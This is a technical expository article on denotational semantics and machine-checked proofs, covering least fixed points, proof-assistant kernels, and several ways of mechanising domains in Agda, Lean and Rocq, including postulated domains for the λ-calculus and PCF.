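# Machine-checked proofs about what programs mean, and what they guarantee for AI software

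## What a program means and what a proof assistant checks

A programming language's syntax determines which strings of symbols count as programs, and its semantics determines what those programs mean. Denotational semantics takes the meaning of a program to be a mathematical object, usually a function, and builds that object from the meanings of the program's parts. A proof assistant, such as Agda, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software that checks every step of the definitions and proofs that people or AI systems write in it. With a denotational semantics and a proof assistant, one can state a claim such as "this procedure returns the derivative of that function" as a theorem and have a computer check its proof. Machine-learning software consists of programs, so the claim can be about that software too.

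Dana Scott and Christopher Strachey developed the denotational approach at the end of the 1960s. They explained their motive in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (1971). A compiler translates source text into machine language, but machines "merely juggle bit patterns", and the concepts of the original language can disappear in translation. They wanted a correspondence between programs and mathematical entities that did not depend on any implementation.

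### Expressions and what they stand for

Their first example needs no computer. A numeral is an expression and a number is the thing it stands for. A binary numeral is 0, or 1, or a shorter numeral ν followed by 0 or 1, and four equations fix the number that each one denotes:

```
V⟦0⟧ = 0        V⟦ν0⟧ = 2 · V⟦ν⟧
V⟦1⟧ = 1        V⟦ν1⟧ = 2 · V⟦ν⟧ + 1
```

The double brackets enclose syntax. Reading 1101 from the left gives 1, 3, 6 and then 13. Reading 001101 also gives 13, so two different expressions can have the same meaning. We need this definition before we can ask whether the usual method of adding binary numerals digit by digit is correct. The method is correct if V⟦ν ⊕ μ⟧ = V⟦ν⟧ + V⟦μ⟧, where ⊕ is the manipulation of digits and + is addition of numbers. This can be proved by induction on the length of the numerals.

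Programs also change memory. Lennon-Bertrand, in *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics*, works with a small language, IMP, that has integers, memory locations such as X and Y, assignment, sequencing, conditionals and while loops. A state s is a function that gives the integer stored in each location. An operational semantics describes the steps of a run: from the state X = 3, Y = 0, the program X := X + 1; Y := 2 * X moves first to X = 4, Y = 0 and then to X = 4, Y = 8. The denotational semantics of the same program is the function that takes any state X = x, Y = y to the state X = x + 1, Y = 2(x + 1). It contains no intermediate state. Apart from loops, the main equations are these:

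```
⟦n⟧(s)       = n
⟦L⟧(s)       = s(L)
⟦A + A′⟧(s)  = ⟦A⟧(s) + ⟦A′⟧(s)
⟦skip⟧(s)    = s
⟦L := A⟧(s)  = s, with the content of L changed to ⟦A⟧(s)
⟦C; C′⟧(s)   = ⟦C′⟧(⟦C⟧(s))
⟦if B then C else C′⟧(s) = ⟦C⟧(s) if ⟦B⟧(s) = true, otherwise ⟦C′⟧(s)
```

Each right-hand side uses nothing about the immediate parts except their denotations. This property is called compositionality, and it is the main reason people use denotational semantics. Suppose ⟦P⟧ = ⟦Q⟧, and P occurs somewhere inside a large program. The equation for the construct directly around P uses only ⟦P⟧, not the text of P, so replacing P with Q leaves that construct's denotation unchanged. The same argument applies to each enclosing construct, up to the whole program. A programmer who wants to replace X := X + X with X := 2 * X therefore needs to compare only those two commands, however long the program around them is.

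An operational definition of equivalence can also justify replacing part of a program with an equivalent part, but this takes more proof work. *Program Equivalence*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations with machine-checked proofs, defines two commands as equivalent if, from every starting state, either both run forever or both stop in the same state. Replacement then needs a theorem for each construct of the language, and the theorem for while loops needs an induction over the execution. A proof development from the University of Oregon defines equivalence by denotations instead and also proves that it is compatible with every construct.

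Programs with equal denotations can still differ in performance. *Domain-Theoretic Foundations of Functional Programming* (2006) explains that denotational semantics captures what a program computes and ignores how it does so, including the time and space it takes. Every theorem above would still hold if the replacement Q were a thousand times slower than P.

### Loops and least fixed points

A while loop tests its condition and, if the condition holds, runs its body and starts again. So the loop ought to have the same denotation as its own first step:

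```
⟦while B do C⟧ = ⟦if B then (C; while B do C) else skip⟧
```

As a definition this is circular, because the loop occurs on both sides. It is better to read it as an equation to solve, w = F(w), in which the unknown w is a function on states and

```
F(v)(s) = v(⟦C⟧(s)) if ⟦B⟧(s) = true, otherwise s
```

A solution is a fixed point of F, but nothing so far ensures that there is exactly one. For the loop "while true do skip", F(v) is v itself, so every function is a solution. Some recursive definitions have no solution. For example, no function from integers to integers satisfies f(x) = f(x) + 1.

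The remedy is to count "no result" as a possible result. It is written ⊥, pronounced "bottom", and is the denotation of a computation that never ends. Arithmetic on ⊥ gives ⊥, so the function that is ⊥ everywhere now solves f(x) = f(x) + 1. This is the right solution because a program with that definition would call itself forever.

Scott's theory then orders results by how much information they carry. Among integers the order ⊑ is flat: ⊥ lies below every integer, and no integer lies below another. For functions, f ⊑ g means that g agrees with f wherever f gives a result, and may give results in further places. A domain is any set with such an order that has a least element and in which every increasing chain d₀ ⊑ d₁ ⊑ d₂ ⊑ … has a least upper bound, which serves as its limit. (Scott and Strachey asked for more structure than this and worked with complete lattices, which also have a top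 element.)

A function between domains is continuous if it preserves the order and the limits of chains. Preserving the order means that learning more about the input never invalidates what is already known about the output. Lennon-Bertrand gives a counterexample for the limit condition, on the chain 0 ⊑ 1 ⊑ 2 ⊑ … with a limit ω on top. The function f sends every finite n to 0 and ω to ω. It preserves the order but not the limit, so it is not continuous. If n is the number of items that have arrived on an endless input stream, f produces nothing after any finite amount of input and everything once the infinite stream is complete, which no program could do.

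The factorial function shows how all this yields a meaning. Its recursive definition is

```
f(x) = if x = 0 then 1 else x · f(x − 1)
```

and the corresponding F takes a function f to the function with value 1 at 0 and x · f(x − 1) elsewhere. Start from f₀, which is ⊥ everywhere, and apply F again and again:

| | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
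| f₁ = F(f₀) | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₂ = F(f₁) | ⊥ | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₃ = F(f₂) | ⊥ | 1 | 1 | 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₄ = F(f₃) | ⊥ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | ⊥ |

The 6 in the last row, for instance, is 3 · f₃(2) = 3 · 2. In general, fₙ(x) is x! when 0 ≤ x < n and ⊥ otherwise, which is what an interpreter could compute if it had to stop after n calls. The functions form an increasing chain. For any x ≥ 0, fₙ(x) is ⊥ while n ≤ x and x! from n = x + 1 onwards. The limit f∞ is therefore the factorial function on the non-negative integers and ⊥ on the negative ones.

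By Kleene's fixed point theorem, a continuous F on a domain has a least fixed point, which is the limit of f₀ = ⊥, f₁ = F(⊥), f₂ = F(F(⊥)) and so on. By continuity, F applied to this limit is the limit of the F(fₙ). These are the same terms without the first one, so they have the same limit, which is therefore a fixed point. If g is any fixed point, then f₀ ⊑ g because f₀ is the least element, and fₙ ⊑ g implies fₙ₊₁ = F(fₙ) ⊑ F(g) = g. By induction, every fₙ lies below g, and so does their limit.

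The word "least" matters even for the factorial. The function that agrees with f∞ on the non-negative integers and returns 0 on every negative one also satisfies the recursive equation, because 0 = x · 0. But a program defined by this equation, when called on −1, goes on to −2, −3, −4 and never stops, and only the least solution matches that behavior. Similarly, every function is a solution for "while true do skip", and the loop denotes the least of them, which is ⊥ everywhere.

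While loops get their meaning in the same way: ⟦while B do C⟧ is the least fixed point of the F given above for loops. Lennon-Bertrand carries this out for the loop

```
while X > 0 do (Y := X * Y; X := X − 1)
```

and finds that it takes a state X = x, Y = y with x ≥ 0 to the state X = 0, Y = x! · y, and leaves a state with negative x alone. That a real run ends in the state that the denotation predicts is a separate theorem, adequacy, which needs its own proof.

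### Statements as types, proofs as programs

In everyday programming, types sort data into kinds such as integers, lists and truth values. Agda, Lean and Rocq have types expressive enough to state theorems, and a program of such a type is a proof of the theorem. MPRI's *Proof Assistants*, the notes of a Paris master's course, explains that proving "A implies B" means defining a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, the proof that Q holds if P holds and P implies Q is a program that takes x of type P and f of type P → Q and returns f(x). Similarly, the proof of a statement about all integers is a function that takes an integer and returns a proof of the statement for that integer. A false statement such as 1 = 0 is a type that no program has.

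This is why these systems do not allow functions to run forever. If a user could define a function that only calls itself, it could be given any type, even 1 = 0, because it would never return a value that could have the wrong type. The Lean developers' blog demonstrates this with an unbounded search, and *Recursive Definitions* in the Lean Language Reference compares it to arguing that a proposition is true because it is true. The Agda Wiki adds that checking a type may require running program code that appears in it, so a program that loops forever can make the checker do the same.

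Users must therefore write recursion that visibly terminates. Agda's *Termination Checking* describes the main rule, structural recursion, under which a function may call itself only on a strict part of its argument. Factorial on the natural numbers passes, since the call for n + 1 uses the result for n. An interpreter for IMP that handles a while loop by calling itself on the same loop fails, and some IMP programs do run forever. Domains are thus awkward to define inside Agda or Rocq, and *Postulated Domain Notation* assumes them in Agda instead of constructing them.

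A user makes such an assumption with a postulate, which Lean and Rocq users call an axiom. Agda's *Postulates* defines it as a declaration of an element of a type without a definition of that element. When the type is a statement, the postulate asserts the statement without proof. A user can even postulate an element of the empty type, which makes every statement provable. Agda's --safe option forbids postulates for this reason, and the Agda manual recommends making assumptions explicit parameters of a module, so that anyone who uses the results has to supply them.

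Few people write large proofs directly as programs. In Rocq and Lean, they usually enter tactics, which are commands that search, simplify and assemble the proof term. Tactics can be complicated and can have bugs. A much smaller component, the kernel, receives the finished term and checks that its type is the statement of the theorem. The Rocq Prover manual calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion, and the Lean manual describes a kernel that only checks proof terms. Neither a faulty tactic nor a language model that proposes a proof can make a false theorem pass, provided the kernel is correct. Work on *Lean4Lean* (2024), which verifies a checker for Lean in Lean, exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

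### A small equivalence, proved by hand

Compilers sometimes unroll a loop by writing out its first round separately. This is harmless if "while B do C" and "if B then (C; while B do C) else skip" have the same denotation. We wanted this equation to hold when we introduced loops above, and we can now prove it from the loop's definition. Let w be ⟦while B do C⟧, the least fixed point of F, and let s be any state.

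```
⟦if B then (C; while B do C) else skip⟧(s)
  = ⟦C; while B do C⟧(s) if ⟦B⟧(s) = true, otherwise ⟦skip⟧(s)
  = w(⟦C⟧(s)) if ⟦B⟧(s) = true, otherwise s
  = F(w)(s)
  = w(s)
```

The first line of the calculation uses the equation for conditionals, the second uses the equations for sequencing and skip, the third uses the definition of F, and the last uses the fact that w is a fixed point.

A proof assistant would treat these steps differently. The first three only unfold definitions, and the kernel can confirm them by computing. The fourth depends on Kleene's theorem, which applies only if F is continuous. A proof on paper can treat continuity briefly (Lennon-Bertrand leaves it as an exercise), but the assistant requires either a proof or a postulate. The proof is easy here because the value of F(v) at a state depends on the value of v at no more than one state. A human reader would hardly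 notice another step, from showing that two functions agree on every state to concluding that they are equal. Rocq needs an axiom for this, function extensionality, and the *Program Equivalence* chapter loads the library module that contains it.

Software Foundations also proves that unrolling a loop gives an equivalent program, with equivalence defined by execution. Its checked proof script handles each direction of the equivalence separately and splits each into two cases, depending on whether the loop body runs. The proof uses no fixed points, since the rules of execution already describe how a loop proceeds.

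The kernel does not check, in either version, that the definitions match the language programmers use. If somebody defined ⟦C⟧(s) = s for every command C, the kernel would still accept a proof of loop unrolling, and it would also accept a proof that any two commands are equivalent.

### From intention to machine

Any guarantee about a running program depends on a chain:

intention → specification → semantics → program text → compiled code → machine

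A checked theorem covers only the links that appear in its statement. Let P be the factorial loop above, and consider the theorem that for every integer x ≥ 0, ⟦P⟧ takes the state X = x, Y = 1 to a state in which Y = x!. This statement includes the specification (the factorial and the condition x ≥ 0), the semantics (the brackets ⟦ ⟧) and the program text P, but not the two ends of the chain.

A proof assistant cannot check whether a specification matches what the person who ordered the program intended, unless someone has written that intention down in the proof assistant. For example, if P starts with X = −3 and Y = 1, it stops at once with Y = 1. If the customer expected an error message for negative input, the program is wrong even though the theorem is still true.

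The semantics of IMP uses the integers of mathematics, which have no upper limit, but many processors compute with 64-bit words. The largest number that fits into such a word is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and 21! is about 5.1 × 10¹⁹. If a compiler translates the arithmetic of P into ordinary 64-bit instructions, the compiled program gives the wrong answer from x = 21 onwards, although the theorem is again true. Scott and Strachey set out to give programs a meaning that is independent of every implementation, and such a meaning does not describe how any particular implementation behaves.

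For a proof to cover the compiled code, someone has to prove a theorem about compilation, which requires a semantics that describes the source language's arithmetic as the compiler implements it. Such theorems exist, and Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents* lists CompCert, a verified C compiler, among the system's flagship projects. Even with such a theorem, the processor may not execute its instructions as its manual describes.

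## Giving recursive programs a meaning inside a proof assistant

On paper, least fixed points give IMP's loops their meaning. This definition cannot be translated directly into Agda, Lean or Rocq, where every function has to terminate. The result type has to allow for computations that never end, and the equation for loops has to pass the termination check. Several approaches meet both requirements, and each makes some proofs easier and others harder.

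### Programs as data or as functions

Anyone who mechanises a language first has to decide how its programs enter the proof assistant. In a deep embedding, the syntax is a data type. Part of IMP might look like this in Agda:

```
data Com : Set where
  skip   : Com
  assign : Loc → Exp → Com
  seq    : Com → Com → Com
  while  : BExp → Com → Com
```

The semantics is then a function that maps each element of Com to its denotation. A shallow embedding has no type Com. The user writes X := X + 1 directly as the Agda function that updates the state. This saves a lot of work because Agda already handles variables and types. But the resulting function doesn't record the program text, so users can't state a theorem about "every command C" or prove it by induction on C. Compiler correctness proofs therefore need a deep embedding.

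A formalisation can mix deep and shallow embedding. In *Mechanising Denotational Semantics in Agda*, Mosses, Cockx and Reus (2026) define the syntax of each language as a data type but write the denotations as ordinary Agda functions. They point out that deeply embedding the mathematical notation as well can take much more effort.

### Functions that carry continuity proofs

The most direct approach is to define domains inside the proof assistant and prove Kleene's theorem there. *Formalizing Domains, Ultrametric Spaces and Semantics of Programming Languages* (Benton, Birkedal and colleagues, 2010) does this in Coq, building on a library that Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote for networks of programs that exchange streams of data. It defines a domain as a record containing a type, an order, a function that computes the limit of any increasing chain, and proofs that the order and the limits behave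 as they should. A continuous function is also a record, containing a function and a proof that it is continuous.

The least-fixed-point operator accepts only such records. It returns the limit of the chain from Kleene's theorem. Ordinary recursion on n produces the n-th term, so the definition passes the termination check.

The price is a continuity proof for every function. Take h(x) = f(x)(g(x)), where f and g are continuous and f(x) is itself a continuous function. An h of this kind turns up whenever a program applies one expression to another and both mention the variable x. To show that h preserves the order, suppose x ⊑ y. Then

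```
f(x)(g(x)) ⊑ f(y)(g(x)) ⊑ f(y)(g(y))
```

because f preserves the order and the order compares functions argument by argument, and because g and f(y) preserve the order too. For limits, let d be the limit of a chain d₀ ⊑ d₁ ⊑ d₂ ⊑ … and write ⊔ₙ for the limit as n grows:

```
f(d)(g(d)) = (⊔ₙ f(dₙ))(g(d))         f preserves limits
           = ⊔ₙ f(dₙ)(g(d))           limits of functions go argument by argument
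           = ⊔ₙ f(dₙ)(⊔ₘ g(dₘ))       g preserves limits
           = ⊔ₙ ⊔ₘ f(dₙ)(g(dₘ))       each f(dₙ) preserves limits
           = ⊔ₖ f(dₖ)(g(dₖ))          see below
```

For the last step, let k be the larger of n and m. Then f(dₙ)(g(dₘ)) ⊑ f(dₖ)(g(dₖ)), so the double limit lies below the single one. The double limit also lies above the single one, because it includes every term of the single one.

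A textbook would probably skip these continuity proofs, but a proof assistant requires them. A primitive S that takes f, g and x to f(x)(g(x)) needs three, showing that S f g depends continuously on x, S f on g, and S on f. Mosses and colleagues cite the proof for S in an existing Agda library as an example of how detailed such proofs must be. In *Lightweight Agda Formalization of Denotational Semantics*, Mosses considers explicit continuity proofs impractical for a language as large as Scheme.

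Writing h as ev ∘ ⟨f, g⟩ leaves less to prove. Here ⟨f, g⟩ sends x to the pair (f(x), g(x)), and ev applies the first component of a pair to the second. Once we have proved continuity for composition, pairing and ev, everything built from them is continuous without further argument. Benton and colleagues write all their semantic equations this way. The equations are harder to read because they have no variables, and a mention of x becomes a series of projections out of a nested tuple. Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, has a tactic that reduces the continuity of a term to that of its parts. Agda might support something similar, but Mosses and colleagues are unsure how well it would work.

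Equality also creates extra work. In the Coq library, two elements count as equal if each lies below the other, even when they are different objects. A type with an equivalence relation of this sort is a setoid, and the user has to prove that each function on it respects the relation. Dockins (2014) later released a large domain theory library for Coq 8.4. According to Mosses and colleagues, Lennon-Bertrand has since ported it to Rocq 9.1 and rewritten much of it to use observational equality instead of setoids. Under observational equality, functions are equal if they agree on all arguments. Rocq (2026) lists a package for partial orders and fixed point theorems, dated May of that year, that still uses setoids, in order to form quotients without axioms.

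Lean's main mathematical library, mathlib, has a class of complete partial orders, but Reservoir's *Domain Theory in Lean* describes it as painful to use. The class requires a least element and a supremum operation on arbitrary sets, although many domains have suprema only for directed sets (a chain is the simplest case).

### Bottom without excluded middle

In classical mathematics, the domain of natural numbers is the set ℕ with ⊥ added. This definition doesn't work in Agda or Rocq without axioms, because a proof that every chain has a limit must contain a procedure for computing the limit. Let M be any machine, and let cₙ be ⊥ if M is still running after n steps and 0 if it has halted. The limit of this chain is 0 if M halts and ⊥ otherwise. If we can always tell whether an element of the domain is a number or ⊥, then a procedure for computing limits would tell us whether M halts, which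 would solve the halting problem.

A user can assume excluded middle, the axiom that every statement is true or false, and then ℕ with ⊥ is a domain again. The definitions no longer compute, though. De Jong (2019), in *The Scott model of PCF in univalent type theory*, found a way to do without the axiom. PCF is a small typed functional language with natural numbers and an operator fix, where fix t runs by turning into t(fix t). De Jong interprets its numbers in

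```
L(ℕ) = pairs of a statement P and a function from proofs of P to ℕ
```

where P may have at most one proof. The element ⊥ has a false P, so its function never receives an input. The number 5 has a true P and a function that returns 5. The limit of the chain for M consists of the statement "M halts" and a function that returns 0, and one can write it down without knowing whether M halts. For denotations of PCF programs, de Jong also shows that P is always semi-decidable: a search exists that succeeds exactly when P holds.

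The construction relies on univalent foundations, a form of type theory in which users prove, rather than declare, that a type has at most one element. These foundations remove the need for setoids but require tracking universe levels. Agda arranges types in a hierarchy of universes, each a member of the next, and L(ℕ) lies one universe above ℕ because it ranges over statements. It was not obvious that repeated constructions on such domains would stay within a fixed universe, but de Jong (2024) showed in *Domain theory in univalent foundations I* that they do, with Agda inferring the levels. The Coq library used for the earlier PCF work could not verify the levels, so part of that work had to be redone in Agda.

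### Endless computations as data

A second type of result makes the passage of time part of the data:

```
CoInductive Delay A :=
  | now   : A → Delay A
  | later : Delay A → Delay A
```

The keyword CoInductive permits values of infinite depth. A function that builds one may go on forever, as long as it delivers the next constructor after a finite amount of work. Programs run in sequence with an operation, bind, that passes on every later of the first computation and then, if the first computation reaches now a, continues with the second computation on a. This gives IMP's loop the meaning

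```
loop(s) = bind (⟦C⟧(s)) (λ s′. later (loop(s′)))   if ⟦B⟧(s) = true
        = now s                                    otherwise
```

The result of "while true do skip" is later (later (later …)), which serves as ⊥. The factorial loop, started at X = 2, Y = 1, gives later (later (now s)), where s has X = 0 and Y = 2.

The number of rounds is then part of the meaning. A pair of assignments that sets X to 0 and Y to 2 gives `now s`, which is a different element of the type although the final state is the same. One therefore compares results by a relation that ignores any finite number of `later` steps, and shows that every construct respects it. A quotient in which related elements are equal would be nicer, but De Jong recounts why this is difficult. Chapman, Uustalu and Veltri used the axiom of countable choice to show that bind still works properly on the quotient. Escardó and Knapp proved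 that some weak form of the axiom is necessary, and Swan proved that univalent type theory does not supply even the weak form.

Benton and colleagues keep the relation and use a type like this one, with Eps for later and Val for now, to add ⊥ to their domains. Limits are tricky to define because no function can test whether an element is infinite. Their procedure searches all members of a chain in an interleaved order and emits a later for each later it finds. If it reaches a now, all subsequent members of the chain must also end in values, so it collects these values and returns their limit. If it never reaches one, the output is infinite, which is the correct limit.

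Interaction trees extend the delay type with visible events:

```
CoInductive itree E R :=
  | Ret : R → itree E R
  | Tau : itree E R → itree E R
  | Vis : ∀ A, E A → (A → itree E R) → itree E R
```

Ret and Tau correspond to now and later. Vis records a request to the outside world, whose answer has type A, and a function that continues the program from each possible answer. A server that repeatedly reads a number and prints it has a different interaction tree from "while true do skip", but the semantics of IMP, which records only final states, would give both the same denotation because neither finishes.

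### A step budget

An interpreter may also take a number, called fuel, as an extra argument and stop when the fuel reaches zero.

```
run 0 C s                = none
run (n + 1) skip s       = some s
run (n + 1) (L := A) s   = some (s with the content of L changed to ⟦A⟧(s))
run (n + 1) (C; C′) s    = run n C′ s′   if run n C s = some s′, otherwise none
run (n + 1) (while B do C) s
    = some s                      if ⟦B⟧(s) = false
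    = run n (while B do C) s′     if ⟦B⟧(s) = true and run n C s = some s′
    = none                        otherwise
```

The budget shrinks with every call, so the definition passes the termination check and can be run on examples immediately. Both halves of a sequence get the same budget n, so it limits how deeply calls nest, not the total number of steps. The factorial loop started at X = 2 needs a budget of 4, and with 3 the result is `none`.

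A single result of none doesn't show whether the program runs forever or just needs more fuel. So "P stops in state s′" has to be stated as "there is an n for which run n P s = some s′", and "P never stops" as "run n P s = none for every n". Most proofs also need a lemma that more fuel never changes an answer already obtained. With that lemma, the functions run 0, run 1, run 2 and so on form the same kind of increasing chain as the rows of the factorial table, which gives the approximations from Kleene's theorem but not their limit.

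### Guarded recursion

Guarded type theories put the delay into the types. For every type A there is a type ▷A ("later A"), whose elements yield an element of A one step from now. An operation next turns an a that is already at hand into an element of ▷A, and recursion has the type

```
fix : (▷A → A) → A        fix f = f(next(fix f))
```

A recursive definition may refer only to a delayed copy of itself. Defining something as itself would require a function from ▷A to A for every type A. The theory has no such function; if it did, fix would produce an element of every type, including the empty one. One can picture a type as a sequence of sets, where the n-th set contains what can be observed in n steps, and ▷A as the same sequence shifted by one place. The value of fix f at each stage then depends only on the stage before.

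With `Delay A = A + ▷(Delay A)`, the constructor `later` has type `▷(Delay A) → Delay A`, so the looping program is `fix later`. Because the types track productivity, a recursive call can pass through auxiliary functions that would make a check based on the program text reject the program.

One drawback, Mosses notes, is that the steps remain visible in the denotations, which therefore distinguish more programs than Scott's do. Agda has a guarded mode, but it is experimental. Researchers have used it for two calculi of communicating processes and for a language that mixes static and dynamic typing, but Mosses and colleagues know of no convenient library for denotational semantics in it. Benton and colleagues use a closely related idea to interpret the types of a language whose memory can store functions. They work with spaces in which objects that agree for more steps are closer together.

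### When every function is continuous

Around 1980 Dana Scott suggested that domains might simply be sets, with all functions between them continuous, an idea that became synthetic domain theory. *Program Verification in Synthetic Domain Theory* (Reus, 1995) treats domains as sets with closure properties that provide limits of chains, and proves that every function between them is continuous. One can then write denotations as in a textbook, without continuity proofs.

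This is incompatible with excluded middle. Suppose a domain D has two different elements a and b, and define

```
f(x) = b if x = a, otherwise a
```

The function f sends a to a different element b and sends every other element to a, so it has no fixed point, although every continuous function from a domain to itself has one. The definition of f assumes that x = a is either true or false for every x. Intuitionistic logic, which does without excluded middle, allows this case split only if there is a way to decide between the cases, and none exists for a domain such as L(ℕ).

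Work in synthetic domain theory therefore cannot use any library theorem whose proof depends on excluded middle, and mathlib uses classical logic freely. This is one reason de Jong chose ordinary domain theory, which is compatible with excluded middle but doesn't need it. Reus checked a version of the synthetic theory in Lego, a proof assistant of the 1990s, but that version depends on features that Agda lacks. Mosses and colleagues regard a more general account by Alex Simpson as a better candidate, though nobody had mechanised it when they wrote. In their Agda definitions, they postulate that continuous functions are ordinary functions, and they conjecture that a logic like Simpson's would make this consistent.

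### Types that contain their own functions

In the untyped λ-calculus everything is a function and can take anything as its argument, itself included. A domain D for this language should satisfy D = D → D. The obvious Agda definition is

```
data D : Set where
  lam : (D → D) → D
```

Agda rejects a data type D whose constructor lam takes a function from D to D, because its positivity check forbids a data type to occur to the left of an arrow in the argument of one of its own constructors. If Agda accepted D, we could define app(lam f, x) = f(x) and ω = lam(λx. app(x, x)). Then app(ω, ω) would evaluate to app(ω, ω) forever, although neither definition calls itself and the termination check would find nothing wrong. If lam instead took functions from D to the empty type, the same construction would prove a falsehood. In set theory, no set with more than one element can serve as D either, because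 it has more functions to itself than elements.

Scott's solution admits only continuous functions and builds D by approximation. Let D₀ have two elements, ⊥ ⊑ ⊤, and let Dₙ₊₁ be the domain of continuous functions from Dₙ to Dₙ. D₁ has three elements, the two constant functions and the identity, and D₂ has ten. (With only one element in D₀, every later stage would have one element too.) An embedding e takes each stage into the next and a projection p goes back. At the bottom, e₀(d) is the constant function with value d, and p₀(f) = f(⊥). Higher up, the maps convert the argument, apply the function and convert the result:

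```
eₙ₊₁(f) = eₙ ∘ f ∘ pₙ        pₙ₊₁(g) = pₙ ∘ g ∘ eₙ
```

To embed and then project gives back the element one started with, while to project and then embed can only lose information.

An element of the inverse limit D∞ is a sequence d₀, d₁, d₂, … in which each dₙ is the projection of dₙ₊₁. Applying d to x means applying dₙ₊₁ to xₙ for each n and taking the limit of the results in D∞. An element can therefore be applied to itself, because this only involves applying dₙ₊₁ to dₙ. *Domain-Theoretic Foundations of Functional Programming* proves that every element is the limit of its finite-stage approximations. This is why D∞ is isomorphic to its own space of continuous functions. The two are not equal, so a mechanised definition has to apply the conversions fold and unfold where a paper would leave them out.

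Benton and colleagues checked the general construction in Coq and used it to solve D ≅ ℕ + (D → D⊥), where D models the values of an untyped language with numbers. So that users need not work with the sequences that make up the solution, they also proved that the identity on it is the least fixed point of a map that rebuilds an element one layer at a time, which lets users derive induction principles. De Jong constructed D∞ in Agda. Guarded type theory solves such equations with less work if each D on the right-hand side is under ▷, but, as usual with this approach, computation steps remain visible in a program's meaning.

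### Choosing a representation

The choice of representation depends mostly on what the theorems have to state, and a project can use more than one if it proves that they agree.

| Task | Suitable representation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run and test the definition of a simple imperative language | Step budget | Theorems have to mention the budget |
| Describe servers and other programs that interact without end | Interaction trees | Equality must ignore finite delays |
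| Prove equations between higher-order functional programs | Domains with continuity proofs | A proof for every function, or notation without variables |
| Interpret an untyped functional language | Inverse limit | A long construction, and conversions between D and D → D |
| Interpret memory that can store functions | Guarded recursion or the related metric spaces | Step counts stay in the meaning |
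| Copy a large textbook definition almost unchanged | Synthetic domain theory | No excluded middle, and in Agda so far only postulates |

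## Checking an existing language definition in Agda

Many languages already have a denotational semantics on paper. Most editions of the standard for Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, have included one since 1986. Its equations fill several pages and refer to one another, so a proofreader can easily overlook a missing argument. Type checking finds such mistakes, but only if someone enters the equations into the proof assistant nearly as printed, because a thorough rewrite might accidentally remove old mistakes and add new ones.

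Mosses and colleagues therefore copy published definitions into Agda almost word for word. They postulate the domains and the operations on them, so they do not need the continuity proofs. Alex Simpson had suggested to them that one might assume a universe of domains with a well-behaved fixed-point operator in Agda, and do semantics with that.

### Postulated domains

In their Agda code, a domain D is an element of a new type, Domain. It is not itself a type, but it has a carrier ⟪ D ⟫, which is the type of its elements. Slightly simplified, the main declarations are these:

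```
postulate
  Domain    : Set
  ⟪_⟫       : Domain → Set
  ⊥         : ⟪ D ⟫
  _→ᶜ_      : Domain → Domain → Domain
  dom-cts   : ⟪ D →ᶜ E ⟫ ≡ (⟪ D ⟫ → ⟪ E ⟫)
  fix       : ⟪ (D →ᶜ D) →ᶜ D ⟫
  apply-fix : fix φ ≡ φ (fix φ)
```

Set is Agda's universe of ordinary types, and D →ᶜ E stands for the domain of continuous functions from D to E. The declarations include neither an order nor limits. They guarantee that fix φ is a fixed point of φ, but not that it is the least one, so they are too weak to prove that a program which only calls itself denotes ⊥.

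The equation dom-cts has the largest effect. Agda lets users declare an equation as a rewrite rule, and the type checker then replaces every occurrence of the left side with the right side. With dom-cts as a rewrite rule, Agda accepts every function from ⟪ D ⟫ to ⟪ E ⟫ as an element of ⟪ D →ᶜ E ⟫ without a continuity proof. Textbook definitions can safely omit these proofs because they build functions only by abstraction and application from continuous primitives, and all such functions are continuous. But Agda has other ways to define functions, and the rule admits those functions too, whether or not they are continuous.

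The flat domain A +⊥ adds a bottom element ⊥ to an ordinary type A. An injection ↑ maps each a in A to an element ↑a of the domain's carrier, and an operator ♯ extends a function f on A to the flat domain, with f♯(↑a) = f(a) and f♯(⊥) = ⊥.

Mosses and colleagues use postulates instead of the module parameters that the Agda manual recommends, because no released version of Agda at the time allowed rewrite rules on module parameters. A rewrite rule adds no assumption beyond the equation it comes from.

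### The untyped λ-calculus

If a user enters the domain equation for the untyped λ-calculus, D∞ = D∞ →ᶜ D∞, as a definition, the type checker expands D∞ forever. Mosses and colleagues instead postulate D∞ as a domain without a definition, together with a bijection:

```
postulate
  D∞   : Domain
  eqD∞ : D∞ ≅ (D∞ →ᶜ D∞)
```

The bijection provides a function fold, which turns a function on D∞ into an element of D∞, and a function unfold in the other direction. Another rewrite rule reduces unfold (fold f) to f. None of this uses Scott's construction of D∞ from finite stages.

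An environment ρ assigns an element of D∞ to each variable, and ρ [ d / v ] is the same environment except that v now has the value d. Apart from details of Agda's syntax, the semantics consists of three equations:

```
⟦ v ⟧ ρ      = ρ v
⟦ λv. e ⟧ ρ  = fold (λ d → ⟦ e ⟧ (ρ [ d / v ]))
⟦ e₁ e₂ ⟧ ρ  = unfold (⟦ e₁ ⟧ ρ) (⟦ e₂ ⟧ ρ)
```

Apart from fold and unfold, these are the textbook equations, and we can calculate with them. The program (λa. a) b applies the identity function to the variable b, so it should have the value of b:

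```
⟦ (λa. a) b ⟧ ρ
  = unfold (fold (λ d → (ρ [ d / a ]) a)) (ρ b)
  = (λ d → (ρ [ d / a ]) a) (ρ b)
  = ρ b
```

Agda does this calculation automatically. The whole proof of ⟦ (λa. a) b ⟧ ρ ≡ ρ b is the word refl, short for reflexivity, which means that everything equals itself. Agda accepts refl as a proof of x ≡ y when x and y compute to the same expression. Mosses and colleagues use such proofs to test a definition. One test applies a function that ignores its argument to an argument whose evaluation never ends, and confirms that the function still returns its result. They had to comment out another test, of a term that evaluates to itself forever, because the type checker would never have finished.

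### PCF and a part of Scheme

PCF, the small typed language with numbers and a fixed-point operator, needs no bijection because each PCF type has its own domain. The type of numbers has the flat domain of natural numbers, and the type of functions from σ to τ has 𝒟 σ →ᶜ 𝒟 τ. The definition of 𝒟 is recursive over PCF's types, which form an ordinary data type, so it passes the termination check. Terms carry their PCF type as an index, so it is impossible to write a term for the successor of a truth value.

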